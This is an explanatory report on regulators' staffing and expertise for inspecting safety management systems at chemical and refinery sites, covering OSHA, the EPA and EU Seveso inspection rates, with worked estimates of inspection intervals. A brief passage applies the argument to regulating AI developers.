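# Regulator expertise and staffing for evaluating safety management systems

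## What a regulator must judge when the law requires a safety management system

A safety management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and checks a company uses to control its risks. Governments require one in industries where a single accident can kill many people, such as oil refining, chemicals and offshore drilling. Inspecting one differs from the usual work of checking a machine against a rule, and this difference largely determines how many inspectors a regulator needs and what they have to know.

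Many safety rules require a specific measure. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example "Install a particular type of valve" in a presentation on regulatory design. An inspector who can recognise the valve can check compliance in minutes. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (National Academies, 2018) gives a similar example from pipelines. Engineers understand well how steel pipe corrodes from the outside, and a low-voltage current applied to the pipe prevents this corrosion under a wide range of conditions, so US and Canadian regulators require the current.

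A rule that requires a management system leaves the choice of measures to the company. The company must find its hazards, decide how to control them, record its decisions and keep them under review. The inspector has little to compare the plant with except the company's own plan, which may be wrong.

A refinery, for example, must have a written procedure for approving changes to the plant, which the industry calls management of change. Someone proposes a different pump or a different steel, engineers review how the change affects the hazards, and a manager signs. An inspector can check that the procedure exists and the forms are signed, but it is much harder to tell whether the engineers reviewed the right thing.

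The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) describes how Chevron's specialists recommended replacing a whole line of corroding pipe at its refinery in Richmond, California, with a more resistant metal. In 2006 a management-of-change review limited the replacement to a small section. The rest stayed in service until August 2012, when part of it ruptured and a cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees. They all escaped, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, called the management-of-change rule "activity-based" because it required the company to carry out a review but not to act on good advice. No regulator cited Chevron for narrowing the review.

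To see the fault, an inspector would have needed to know enough about corrosion to doubt that a short replacement was sufficient. Even then, on the Board's reading, the inspector would have had little in the rule to cite. The Board's investigators favoured a different kind of law, so they had reason to stress the rule's weakness more than the difficulty of the inspection.

The same difficulty now arises with developers of artificial intelligence. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed technical rules, and the EU's AI Act already requires a risk management system for AI in high-risk uses. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight companies may only "go through the motions", so the regulator needs someone who can tell when that is happening.

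### Four legal regimes

The Process Safety Management (PSM) standard dates from 1992 and applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of highly hazardous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, enforces it, except in states such as California that run their own programmes under OSHA's oversight. OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2026) describes the standard as emphasising "documented management controls" over specific engineering requirements. The employer must analyse the hazards of each process and renew the analysis at least every five years, certify its operating procedures annually, manage changes by a written procedure, and audit its own compliance at least every three years. The employer keeps the resulting records, and OSHA sees them when its inspectors visit.

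The Risk Management Program (RMP) rule, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1996, protects the public around a site, while OSHA's standard protects the workers on it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a large overlap between the two, so a company can satisfy both agencies with one system. The EPA rule requires the company to write instructions for each process on eight topics, including initial startup, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. The company also files a risk management plan with the EPA, and EPA or state inspectors may arrive unannounced to check that the plan meets the rule and that the company follows the plan.

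The European Union's Seveso III Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), covers major-accident hazards. Each member state appoints its own inspectorates, which the directive calls competent authorities. Operators of upper-tier sites, which hold larger quantities of dangerous substances than lower-tier sites, send the authority a safety report. Article 20 requires inspections that examine "technical, organisational or managerial" systems. The operator must be able to demonstrate that it has taken appropriate measures, and the inspector must make sure that the safety report matches the site. Inspections go ahead whether or not the report has arrived.

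A safety case is a company's written argument, with evidence, that its risks are controlled. Britain's Health and Safety Executive enforces a safety case regime for offshore oil and gas, and Australia and Norway have adopted versions of it. The company has to show that it has brought risk "as low as reasonably practicable", roughly the point at which any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. The regulator assesses the document and then inspects the installation against it. The Chemical Safety Board's investigators wanted American regulators to consider this model for refineries, and they stressed the need for inspectors whose skills match those of the industry. The National Academies' committee attributes the British choice to the way offshore disasters tend to arise, from many conditions on one installation acting together. Even in Britain, the safety case supplements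 narrow technical rules for the risks that engineers already understand.

### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer called the approach behind these laws management-based regulation. They sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which government steps in. A technology-based rule specifies what the company does, as with the valve. A performance-based rule specifies a result, such as the maximum exposure of workers to a chemical, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies earlier, while the company is planning. The company must study its hazards, plan how to control them and, under most such laws, carry out the plan. According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), people sometimes mislabel these rules as performance-based. The label is misleading because a company can comply with a management-based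 rule without reaching any measured level of safety.

Laws that require a safety management system make the company do the safety analysis because it knows its own plant better than any official does. If companies in an industry resemble one another and their technology is stable, a regulator can work out the right device and require it. If the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a limit. Chemical plants meet neither condition. They differ widely in equipment and materials, and explosions are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of how well a plant is run.

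But the official's ignorance is still a problem at the inspection, when someone has to decide whether the company's analysis is any good. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions which rule out fixed measures also make it harder to say what good management is.

A small model shows why a regulator cannot take the analysis on trust. Suppose that a study of a plant's hazards has a one in ten chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the company. The study has an expected value of $100,000, and the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. Suppose the study also has a one in ten chance of finding a fix that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected value becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or minus $100,000, and the company would rather not do the study. If the law requires the study anyway,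 the company has a motive to do it badly, or to leave out of the plan whatever an inspector is unlikely to spot.

They argue that a regulator in that position needs access to the data behind the plan, the technical ability to judge whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check that the company follows the plan. They conclude that management-based regulation "requires a very different profile of governmental capacities" from other kinds of regulation.

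This demand is lighter the more the company's interests already match the public's. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Where a plan pays for itself, the regulator mainly has to check that the company made a serious effort to write it. The regulator's job is harder when the company gains from neither studying its risks nor reducing them, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common situation.

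There is some evidence that management rules reduce harm even with imperfect inspection. After the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made meat and poultry plants adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, Salmonella became 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer also report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but this is weak support for the PSM standard, which took effect only in 1992. They caution that such before-and-after comparisons do not control for other causes. The comparisons also cannot separate the effect of the companies' planning from the effect of the inspectors.

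### Three questions for an inspector

An inspector can ask whether a company's safety management system has the required documents, whether people follow them, and whether they control the risk.

Inspectors can easily check whether the required parts of a safety management system exist. Under the PSM standard, an inspector can ask for the hazard analysis and see whether it is less than five years old, then look for this year's certification of the operating procedures and the last two audit reports. A careful person with a checklist can do most of this, and the answers are rarely open to dispute.

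Finding out whether people follow the documents takes longer. The inspector has to read maintenance and training records, talk to operators as well as managers, and watch work being done. Often the relevant work is not happening during the visit. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to enforce management rules on fish processors, its inspectors came once a year and looked at a single product line, which was not running in about half of the visits. They then relied on the company's own records, although a company has little reason to record its lapses faithfully.

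Judging whether the system controls the risk takes the most skill and time. The inspector needs to understand the chemistry and equipment well enough to work out independently what could go wrong, because the worst gap in a hazard analysis is a hazard the company left out. The inspector also needs to trace a few hazards from the analysis to the choice of safeguard to the condition of the actual pipe or valve.

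The USDA's experience shows what happens when inspectors lack that skill. Its inspectors were continuously present in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, yet government auditors found in 2002 that they could judge only whether a plant carried out its plan, not whether the plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete, a fault the resident inspectors had not been equipped to find. The sample covers under one percent of plants, and if the department chose plants it already suspected, the share with violations overstates the problem.

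OSHA made similar distinctions when it planned how to enforce the PSM standard. Its *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992), a since-archived instruction to inspectors, set out the Program Quality Verification (PQV) inspection. Inspectors were to evaluate the company's programme for each part of the standard, compare the quality of its procedures with accepted industry practice, and verify through records, interviews and observation that staff carried them out. Comparison with industry practice is a workable substitute for judging the risk directly where good practice exists, but it does not help inspectors find a mistake that the whole industry makes.

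### The regulator's capacity

A regulator's capacity to do this work depends on how many inspectors it has, how long they spend on each inspection, and how competent they are. With a fixed budget, increasing one means reducing another.

The more hours an agency spends on each inspection, the fewer sites it can visit. If an agency has 400 sites to cover and ten inspectors who can each spend 1,000 hours a year on inspections, it can make 200 visits a year at 50 inspector-hours each and reach every site every two years. At 500 inspector-hours each, it can make 20 visits a year and reach every site every twenty years. OSHA accepted this tradeoff in 1992, when it warned that PQV inspections would use so many resources that it could perform "only a limited number" each year.

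Competence also requires money and time. Experienced engineers command higher pay than generalists, and training takes inspectors away from sites. An inspector who knows where refineries usually fail should find the weak point sooner, which recovers some of that investment. An agency cannot make up for missing competence with more hours. The USDA had people in its plants all the time and still could not assess the plans. The FDA had far fewer inspectors for the number of sites and could not get to most of the work it wanted to observe.

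The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* concludes that a regulator should weigh its own capabilities and resources when it chooses a type of rule. This advice is easy to neglect with management-based rules, because a regulator can write them without the expertise that detailed technical standards require, but then needs much of that expertise for inspections.

OSHA's 1992 instruction shows one way to ration expertise. To lead a PQV inspection, an officer needed experience in the chemical industry and two specialised courses. Officers with less training could handle complaints about some parts of the standard, including worker training, contractors, permits for welding and similar hot work, and emergency planning, but not hazard analysis or management of change.

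## How many chemical sites US federal inspectors reach

Two formulas show how many sites an inspectorate can reach and how often:

inspections per year = inspectors × field hours per inspector ÷ hours per inspection

inspection interval = sites ÷ inspections per year

Field hours are the hours an inspector has left for inspections after training, leave and office work. The inspection interval is the average number of years between planned inspections of a site at the current inspection rate.

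OSHA has 618 federal inspectors and estimates that 8,970 sites come under the PSM standard. If each inspector had 1,000 field hours a year and spent a tenth of them at these sites, the total would be 618 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 61,800 hours a year. The 1,000 hours and the tenth are round numbers for illustration.

| Hours per inspection | Inspections per year | Inspection interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 145 years |
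| 100 | 618 | 14.5 years |
| 25 | 2,472 | 3.6 years |

The 100 hours in the middle row are also illustrative. The other two rows use hours OSHA has reported: 1,000 for a refinery inspection between 2007 and 2011, and 25 for its average inspection at that time.

### Refineries at 1,000 hours each

A National Emphasis Program (NEP) is a temporary OSHA campaign that directs inspections at one hazard or industry. OSHA launched one for oil refineries in June 2007. Inspectors spent about 1,000 hours on each refinery, 40 times the average for an OSHA inspection, according to *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012), a presentation by the coordinator of OSHA's process safety management work.

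Inspectors worked through two lists of questions, one fixed and one that OSHA could change, with guidance on how to judge the answers. They found an average of 11.2 violations per inspection, and penalties averaged $76,821. In PSM inspections before 2007, including the long PQV inspections, the averages were 2.3 violations and $2,950 in penalties.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of sites. Accidents, complaints or referrals prompted 73 percent of the earlier inspections, which were not confined to refineries. A refinery has far more equipment that inspectors can find fault with than a cold store that uses ammonia. Marshall also credited the question lists and better training of inspectors.

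About 70 percent of the refinery violations fell under four parts of the PSM standard: equipment maintenance, technical information about each process, operating procedures and hazard analysis. Many were management faults that an inspector could find by following a company's own paperwork. In 52 cases the employer had not dealt with the findings of its hazard analysis. Marshall concluded that refineries were not resolving findings from hazard analyses and audits at the rate he expected of large, sophisticated employers.

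The campaign ended in 2011 in the areas that federal OSHA inspects, by which time OSHA had inspected every eligible refinery there. Sites in its Voluntary Protection Program, which recognises employers for good safety management, were not eligible. In a later instruction to inspectors, *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017), OSHA said the drawback of the method was the "significant resources" that each inspection needed. An inspector with 1,000 field hours a year can complete one such inspection a year. At that rate, all 618 federal inspectors would need more than 14 years to inspect the 8,970 PSM sites, even if they did nothing else.

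### Shorter lists for chemical plants

OSHA had already begun to try a different inspection method, with the stated aim of making more inspections in less time. In July 2009 it started a pilot programme for chemical sites other than refineries in three of its regions, and in November 2011 it extended the programme nationwide.

Under the chemical NEP, the inspector selects one or more units of the plant and asks a few questions about them. OSHA uses different questions for ammonia refrigeration, sites that mainly store chemicals, and chemical processing. It does not publish the questions and changes them periodically, so a company cannot prepare only for the ones the inspector will ask.

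By November 2011, 173 pilot inspections of chemical sites had led to citations, which are OSHA's formal notices of violation. According to Marshall, these inspections averaged 8.4 citations and $31,587 in proposed penalties. Refinery inspections found 11.2 violations per 1,000 hours, a rate at which finding 8.4 would take 750 hours. The shorter pilot inspections almost certainly took less time than that, and so found more violations per hour. But their average overstates how many violations the method finds, because it excludes inspections that found none.

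Inspectors later found fewer violations per inspection. *OSHA Process Safety Management Enforcement*, a presentation by Wanko, the director of the OSHA office responsible for chemical process safety, lists 559 federal inspections under the programme from January 2017 to January 2020. Inspectors found the site in compliance in 34 percent of them, and another 8 percent are labelled "no inspection". The slides give a total of 761 violations of the PSM standard, but their breakdown by part of the standard adds up to 988. The remaining 58 percent of inspections therefore averaged between 2.3 and 3.0 PSM violations each, compared with about 5.2 in the pilot.

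A fall of roughly half could mean that companies had improved or had learned what inspectors tend to ask. It could also mean that OSHA visited different kinds of sites or looked less closely. The figures don't show which of these happened.

Under the short method, an inspector can also reach a site without directly checking most of it, for example by examining one unit in a plant that has ten. The inspector may still find a fault in the company's procedure for approving changes, since the same managers apply it everywhere and it probably affects all ten units. But a corroded pipe in another unit will go unnoticed. Area directors can expand an inspection when the first answers worry them, which covers some of the unchecked units but uses the hours that the short list was meant to save.

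In 2017 OSHA brought refineries into the chemical programme and began to inspect them by the short method too. One reason it gave was that refineries had continued to have serious accidents. Its list of cases since 2010 includes at least 16 deaths, seven of them from the rupture of one heat exchanger. These accidents are not good evidence against the long inspections, because nobody knows how many would have happened without those inspections.

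### Counting the sites

The 559 inspections amount to about 186 a year. Calculating the average time between inspections of a site also requires the number of PSM sites, but OSHA has no register of them. Employers do not have to notify the agency that the standard applies to them.

OSHA instead builds an estimate from the EPA's database of risk management plans, which held 11,329 sites in March 2025. For its January 2026 paperwork estimate, OSHA first removed 848 sites in California, Delaware and New Jersey, which had similar rules before the PSM standard existed. Of the remaining 10,481, it counted the 6,028 in the EPA's highest programme level, which carries the strictest requirements. It then added 2,942 sites that it believes the PSM standard covers although they are missing from the EPA's highest level or from its database altogether:

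- 603 sites with reactive chemicals
- 1,507 with flammable liquids that the EPA's rule leaves out
- 459 from the EPA's lowest programme level
- 373 makers of explosives and fireworks

The total is 8,970. The first three additions use percentages that OSHA's technical staff judged reasonable. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, objected that the EPA's database is a poor basis for the estimate because OSHA's standard applies to much smaller quantities of chemicals. OSHA accepted that more data would help but kept its method. If the Council is right, there are more sites than OSHA estimated and the interval between inspections is longer.

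A larger uncertainty comes from the states that run their own programmes. The 559 inspections are federal only, but the 8,970 sites include many that state inspectors cover. OSHA excluded three states from the estimate, but it did so because of their older rules and not to separate federal sites from state ones. The upper row of the next table treats federal inspectors as responsible for every site in the estimate, which is too many. The lower row uses half of them, which is an assumption.

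| Sites that federal inspectors must cover | Interval, all inspections | Interval, planned inspections only |
|---|---|---|
| 8,970 | 48 years | 96 years |
| 4,485 | 24 years | 48 years |

The right-hand column uses the half of the 559 inspections that OSHA had planned. The calculation treats the period as exactly three years, assumes that no site had two inspections, and applies the 2025 number of sites to 2017–2020. It also counts the 8 percent labelled "no inspection". Excluding them raises the 48 years in the upper row to 52. Wanko noted that enforcement under the revised programme began in earnest only in October 2017. If all 559 inspections took place after that date, the 48 years drop to 36.

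A company must renew its hazard analysis at least every five years, and planned inspections are still much further apart than that under each of these adjustments. In the upper row, a typical site would renew its analysis about 19 times between planned visits.

OSHA's area offices choose sites for planned inspections from a randomly ordered list, after removing any that the programme has inspected in the past three years, so visits do not come at regular intervals. With an average of 96 years between planned inspections, a site has roughly a 1 percent chance of one each year and a 27 percent chance over 30 years. The chances differ by industry because OSHA reserved about 45 percent of planned inspections for chemical manufacturers, 25 percent for ammonia refrigeration and 30 percent for other sites. Refineries had a separate annual goal.

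### Why planned inspections come last

Safety Record, a website on workplace safety, ranks OSHA's inspection priorities as imminent danger, deaths and catastrophes, complaints and referrals, and then planned inspections. Planned inspections come last because OSHA selects those sites by neutral criteria, and the inspector may find nothing wrong. A worker's complaint identifies a possible hazard at a particular workplace, and an accident shows that something has already gone wrong, so responding to either is a better use of an inspector's limited time.

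Inspectors make fewer planned inspections when other work increases. Suppose an office can make 100 inspections a year, and 50 of them respond to accidents and complaints. If those rise to 60, planned inspections drop from 50 to 40 and the interval between them grows by a quarter, even though the office has lost no staff.

Inspecting in response to complaints and accidents is a poor way to control major accidents. Workers can see an unguarded saw and complain about it, but they are less likely to notice that a hazard analysis has left something out. A plant can operate for decades with a weak analysis before anyone is hurt, and OSHA moves it to the top of the inspection list only after the accident has happened.

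An emphasis programme protects some planned inspections by setting a number that each region must complete. Before 2007 at most 27 percent of PSM inspections were planned. The share was 62 percent in the chemical pilot and 50 percent in 2017–2020. Almost all the refinery inspections were planned, which is how OSHA reached every eligible site.

Unplanned visits can go beyond the accident or complaint that prompted them. After an accident that involves the PSM standard, inspectors investigate the accident and also carry out a chemical NEP inspection. If the accident or complaint does not involve the standard, they normally look only at the matter reported, unless the area director decides otherwise.

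### OSHA's present staff

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, publishes an annual report on deaths at work. The latest is dated 27 April 2026 and gives enforcement figures for fiscal year 2025, according to Safety+Health's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day* (2026). EHS Today's summary, *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, reports 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, with the federal number the lowest in OSHA's history. Federal OSHA could inspect each workplace once every 191 years with this many inspectors, compared with once every 84 years in 1991.

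The AFL-CIO campaigns for a larger OSHA, so it has reason to choose a striking figure. Its 191 years is also a poor measure of chemical plant inspections because it averages over offices, shops, farms and building sites, most of which OSHA never intends to visit in turn. The 8,970 PSM sites are less than a tenth of one percent of the 12 million workplaces. OSHA directs an emphasis programme at them, so they receive more visits than the average workplace, but a useful inspection of one takes longer and most inspectors are not allowed to lead it. The 191-year figure could therefore fall while chemical coverage worsened, for example if OSHA moved inspectors from refineries to roofing contractors, whom they can inspect much faster.

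Staffing still affects chemical sites, because every type of inspection draws on the same budget. OSHA carried out 20 percent fewer inspections of all kinds over six months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Labor Department data in *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. If chemical inspections had also fallen by 20 percent from their 2017–2020 rate, there would be about 149 a year, and the 48-year interval would lengthen to 60 years. The overall figure does not show whether chemical inspections fell by that much, or at all.

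The most important number for chemical sites is how many inspectors are trained to lead a PSM inspection. In 2017 OSHA set the requirement at three courses and participation in at least six PSM inspections, but did not say how many people meet it, and neither did Marshall or Wanko. Wanko listed a national PSM team of four people, including himself, who support the inspectors in the regions.

Because of the requirement of six earlier inspections, the number of people OSHA can train depends on how many inspections it does. With 186 inspections a year and room for two trainees on each, OSHA could give 62 people the necessary experience each year. With 50 inspections, it could do so for about 17. An agency that cuts its inspections will therefore take longer to rebuild the skill later.

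State programmes add capacity that the federal figures omit. OSHA requires them to take part in the chemical NEP or run a programme at least as effective, and the Virginia Department of Labor and Industry's *Program Directive 14411A* (2023) adopted the federal version. The added capacity may be small. In NASP's *What to Expect from an OSHA PSM Investigation*, an undated interview, Brandi Davis said Oregon usually aims for about 10 PSM inspections a year.

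### The EPA's coverage of RMP sites

The EPA has a better count of its sites than OSHA does, since companies must file a risk management plan. It is also directly responsible for most of those sites. Congress allowed states to take over the programme but did not require them to, and in 2008 only nine states and five local agencies had done so.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program* (February 2009) found that over 65 percent of the 13,672 active sites had not had an on-site inspection or audit since the programme began in 1999. The EPA had inspected or audited about 26 percent of the sites it was responsible for, while state and local agencies had done so at over 70 percent of theirs.

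Staffing probably explains much of this difference. The EPA had the equivalent of 24.35 full-time enforcement posts for 11,529 sites, or 473 sites per post. The state and local agencies had 30.19 posts for 2,143 sites, or 71 per post. The EPA also used 19 people from an employment programme for older workers. If all of them had worked full-time on these inspections, the EPA would have had 266 sites per post. The state and local agencies also covered smaller areas, so their inspectors spent less time travelling.

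The EPA's regions had inspected or audited only 197 of the 493 sites under their responsibility that the agency classed as high-risk. The region that includes Texas and Louisiana had 922 sites per post and had reached only 15 percent of its 185 high-risk sites. The Inspector General calculated that uninspected high-risk sites were more than five times as likely to have an accident as other uninspected sites. This was a strong argument for choosing sites by risk, though the lack of inspections did not necessarily cause the accidents.

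The EPA set its regions a general target of inspecting 5 percent of their sites each year, starting in fiscal year 2007, though some regions negotiated a lower one. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed in EPA Training and Oversight for Risk Management Program Inspections* (2013) gives the same 5 percent target for fiscal years 2010 to 2012. High-risk sites were to make up 10 percent of inspections in 2010 and 25 percent in the following two years.

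At a target of 5 percent a year, each site would be inspected about once every 20 years. The EPA was then responsible for 11,057 sites, so meeting the target required about 553 inspections a year, or about 12 for each of its 45 RMP inspectors. A third of those inspectors lacked documented proof of the minimum training. If each inspector had 1,000 field hours a year, that allowed roughly 80 hours per inspection.

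Recent inspection counts are well below 553. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, on its programme to reduce chemical accidents, reported 133 RMP inspections in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2024, a pace of about 177 for the full year. If the EPA is still responsible for 86.6 percent of sites, as it was in 2012, it covers about 9,800 of the 11,329 in the database. At 177 inspections a year, it would reach about 1.8 percent of them annually, or each site once every 55 years on average.

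For fiscal year 2025 the EPA reported 472 "compliance monitoring activities" under the same initiative. That category also includes work under other laws, such as the one that requires companies to tell local communities which chemicals they hold, so the figure may overstate the increase in RMP inspections. If all 472 had been RMP inspections, the interval between inspections would be about 21 years. The EPA lists developing more qualified inspectors among the initiative's goals, but the last published count of its RMP inspectors is 45, from 2013.

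In 2007, about 53 percent of RMP sites reported that OSHA's standard also applied to them. If OSHA inspects a plant every 48 years on average and the EPA every 55, and the agencies choose sites independently, a plant covered by both could expect a federal inspection about every 26 years. This estimate combines data from different years and includes visits after accidents. OSHA's rules for drawing up its inspection lists do not account for recent EPA inspections, so one plant can have two visits close together while a neighbouring plant has none.

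## How often European inspectorates visit Seveso sites

Article 20 of the Seveso III Directive allows no more than one year between consecutive visits to an upper-tier site, and no more than three years for a lower-tier site. US law requires the agencies that run the RMP programme to audit companies' plans "periodically", as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes, and lets the agencies choose the interval.

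The directive makes one exception, which lets an authority leave longer gaps between visits if it has based its inspection programme on a "systematic appraisal of major-accident hazards" at the sites concerned. The appraisal must consider at least how much harm the site could do to people and the environment, and how well the company has complied with the directive. Where appropriate, the authority also considers what inspectors found under other EU laws. Article 20 sets no maximum gap for a site that has had an appraisal.

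The European Commission interprets the exception more strictly. Its report on 2019 to 2022, *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), says the appraisal must be at least as effective as visits every one or three years. Article 20 does not contain that condition, and the Commission does not explain how an authority could show it had met it.

Inspectors must also investigate serious complaints, accidents and near misses as soon as possible. After every inspection, the authority has four months to tell the company its conclusions and what the company must do. If inspectors find an important breach, they must return within six months. An authority that inspects more thoroughly will probably find more breaches and so have to make more return visits.

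### How two German authorities rank their sites

Germany has about 3,760 Seveso sites, 34 percent of the EU total, so its use of the exception affects the European average more than any other country's. Regional authorities carry out the inspections, and the states do not all rank sites the same way.

The inspection plan of the environment ministry in the state of Hesse, *Überwachungsplan nach § 17 der 12. BImSchV für Hessen* (2023), has a simple points system.

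| Factor | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances | 1–3 | Lower-tier quantities | At least three times the upper-tier threshold |
| Complexity | 0–3 | Store of packaged goods | Many hazards, with complex or often-changing reactions |
| Surroundings | 0–2 | No homes or other sensitive places nearby | Homes or major roads close by |
| Size | 1–3 | One or two hazardous installations | More than six |
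| Outside hazards | 0–1 | None | For example, a flood zone or a hazardous neighbouring site |
| Compliance | 0–1 | No known significant breach | Known significant breach |

Inspectors visit a site with 2 to 5 points every six years, one with 6 to 9 points every three years, and one with 10 to 13 points every year. The same scale applies to both tiers.

An upper-tier warehouse that stores packaged chemicals on an industrial estate gets 2 points for its quantities, none for complexity or surroundings, and 1 for size. Its total of 3 means inspectors visit every six years, whereas the directive's ordinary limit would require a visit every year. If inspectors find a significant breach, the site gets another point for compliance, but the interval stays at six years. The compliance point changes the interval only for a site that would otherwise have 5 or 9 points.

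A large chemical works close to homes could score 3 for quantities, 3 for complexity, 2 for surroundings and 3 for size. Its total of 11 points would mean a visit every year, however well the company runs it.

Under this system, a site's hazard determines almost all of its score, and the quality of its management counts for 1 point in 13. It makes sense to give hazard most of the weight, because a fault at the chemical works could kill far more people than one at the warehouse. But companies differ in how well they manage the same hazard, and the points hardly reflect that difference. The ministry partly corrects for this by letting officials depart from the score based on their experience with an operator, such as how it has handled malfunctions. They may also do so in justified cases when a site is on the border between two intervals. How much a company's record counts therefore depends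 on the official's judgement.

The regional government in Düsseldorf, in the neighbouring state of North Rhine-Westphalia, gives the company's record a larger formal role. Its inspection plan (Bezirksregierung Düsseldorf, 2025) uses IRAM, a web-based method developed by a project group of the European network of environmental inspectorates. One set of criteria estimates how bad an accident could be, based on the substances, the complexity of the process, the neighbours and the arrangements for limiting damage. Another set affects the estimated likelihood of an accident and covers how the company has handled malfunctions, the state of its safety documents, the results of earlier inspections and its willingness to comply.

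Düsseldorf also sets shorter maximum intervals than Hesse, at three years for upper-tier sites and five for lower-tier sites. The warehouse in the example above would get a visit at least every three years in Düsseldorf and at least every six in Hesse.

The exception can greatly reduce the number of visits an authority has to make. Düsseldorf had 95 upper-tier and 62 lower-tier sites in January 2026. Under the directive's ordinary limits, it would have to make about 116 visits a year (95 + 62 ÷ 3). If it visited every site at the longest interval it allows itself, it would make about 44 (95 ÷ 3 + 62 ÷ 5). The actual number should lie between the two, because riskier sites get shorter intervals under the appraisal.

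### Coverage from 2019 to 2022

The directive applied to 11,059 sites in the 27 member states in 2022, 43 percent of them upper tier. The Commission reports that between 2019 and 2022 inspectors visited 65 percent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 percent in 2015 to 2018, and 86 percent of lower-tier sites at least once every three years, up from 65 percent. Several member states said they had inspected less often because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

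This coverage is far higher than in the United States. If the Commission's percentages are shares of all sites, inspectors made at least 0.65 × 4,755, or 3,091, visits a year to upper-tier sites and 0.86 × 6,304 ÷ 3, or 1,807, to lower-tier sites. That is about 4,900 visits a year, or one per site every 2.3 years on average, even if the remaining sites got no visits. OSHA and the EPA together made about 360 inspections a year under two rules that each cover a similar number of sites, so their inspection intervals are decades long. US state inspectors would have to make about 4,500 inspections a year to close the gap.

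It is harder to tell whether European coverage is improving. *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), written for the European Commission by the engineering consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler, covers 2012 to 2014 and gives a figure for lower-tier sites in the three years before. The Commission's own report, published in 2021, covers 2015 to 2018.

| Period | Upper-tier sites inspected at least yearly | Lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years |
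|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | not given | 42% |
| 2012–2014 | 58% | 77% |
| 2015–2018 | 69–70% | 92% (2021 report) or 65% (2025 report) |
| 2019–2022 | 65% | 86% |

The Commission reported in 2021 that inspectors had visited 6,140 of 6,686 lower-tier sites (92 percent) every three years in 2015–2018, but in 2025 it gave 65 percent for the same period. Coverage afterwards was 86 percent, so it either rose by 21 percentage points or fell by 6, depending on which earlier figure is right.

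The UK's departure from the EU cannot explain the difference, although the earlier report included British sites and the later one did not. The UK had about 940 sites across both tiers. Even if all of them had been lower-tier sites visited on time, removing them would leave 5,200 of 5,746 lower-tier sites visited on time, or 90 percent. The Commission does not comment on the discrepancy. Its 2025 report also gives the increase in the number of sites since 2018 as 168, but the totals it gives, 10,836 and 11,059, differ by 223.

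The upper-tier figures agree much better. They show a rise after 2014 and a modest fall during the pandemic.

### What the percentages leave out

The Commission says that the 35 percent of upper-tier sites without yearly visits come under a systematic appraisal, but it does not say how often inspectors visit them. The interval between visits could be 18 months or, as in Hesse, six years. Some member states counted a site in both groups when it had an appraisal and a yearly visit, so more than 35 percent of upper-tier sites may have an appraisal.

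Some upper-tier sites did not get a yearly visit even where the law required one. Amec Foster Wheeler recalculated the 2012–2014 figure without the countries that used systematic appraisals. In the remaining countries, where yearly visits were compulsory, inspectors visited 79 percent of upper-tier sites yearly. The consultants did not have this breakdown for later years, and the Commission has not published one in its summary reports.

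The Commission's figures don't include the hours spent on each visit, so its percentages would be the same whether visits were short or long. If an inspector has 1,000 field hours a year, 4,900 visits would need 123 inspectors at 25 hours per visit, or 4,900 inspectors at 1,000 hours per visit, as in OSHA's refinery inspections.

Under Hesse's plan, a yearly visit can cover only part of what inspectors need to examine at a site. The ministry wants them to examine all relevant matters, by representative sampling, within six years. They do this in one inspection at sites with a six-year interval, over two inspections at sites with a three-year interval, and across the yearly inspections at sites visited every year. The ministry requires a wider and deeper examination where the hazard is greater, but a site visited six times in six years may still get only one full examination, and inspectors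 might not examine some parts of its management system for years.

Most member states also provide for joint or coordinated inspections under the Seveso directive and the EU's rules on industrial emissions. In Hesse, the authorities for air pollution, water, workplace safety and fire protection normally visit a site together. This saves the company time and brings more kinds of expertise to the site. But in the statistics, a day when five officials look at five subjects counts as one inspection, the same as a day two process safety engineers spend on a single reactor.

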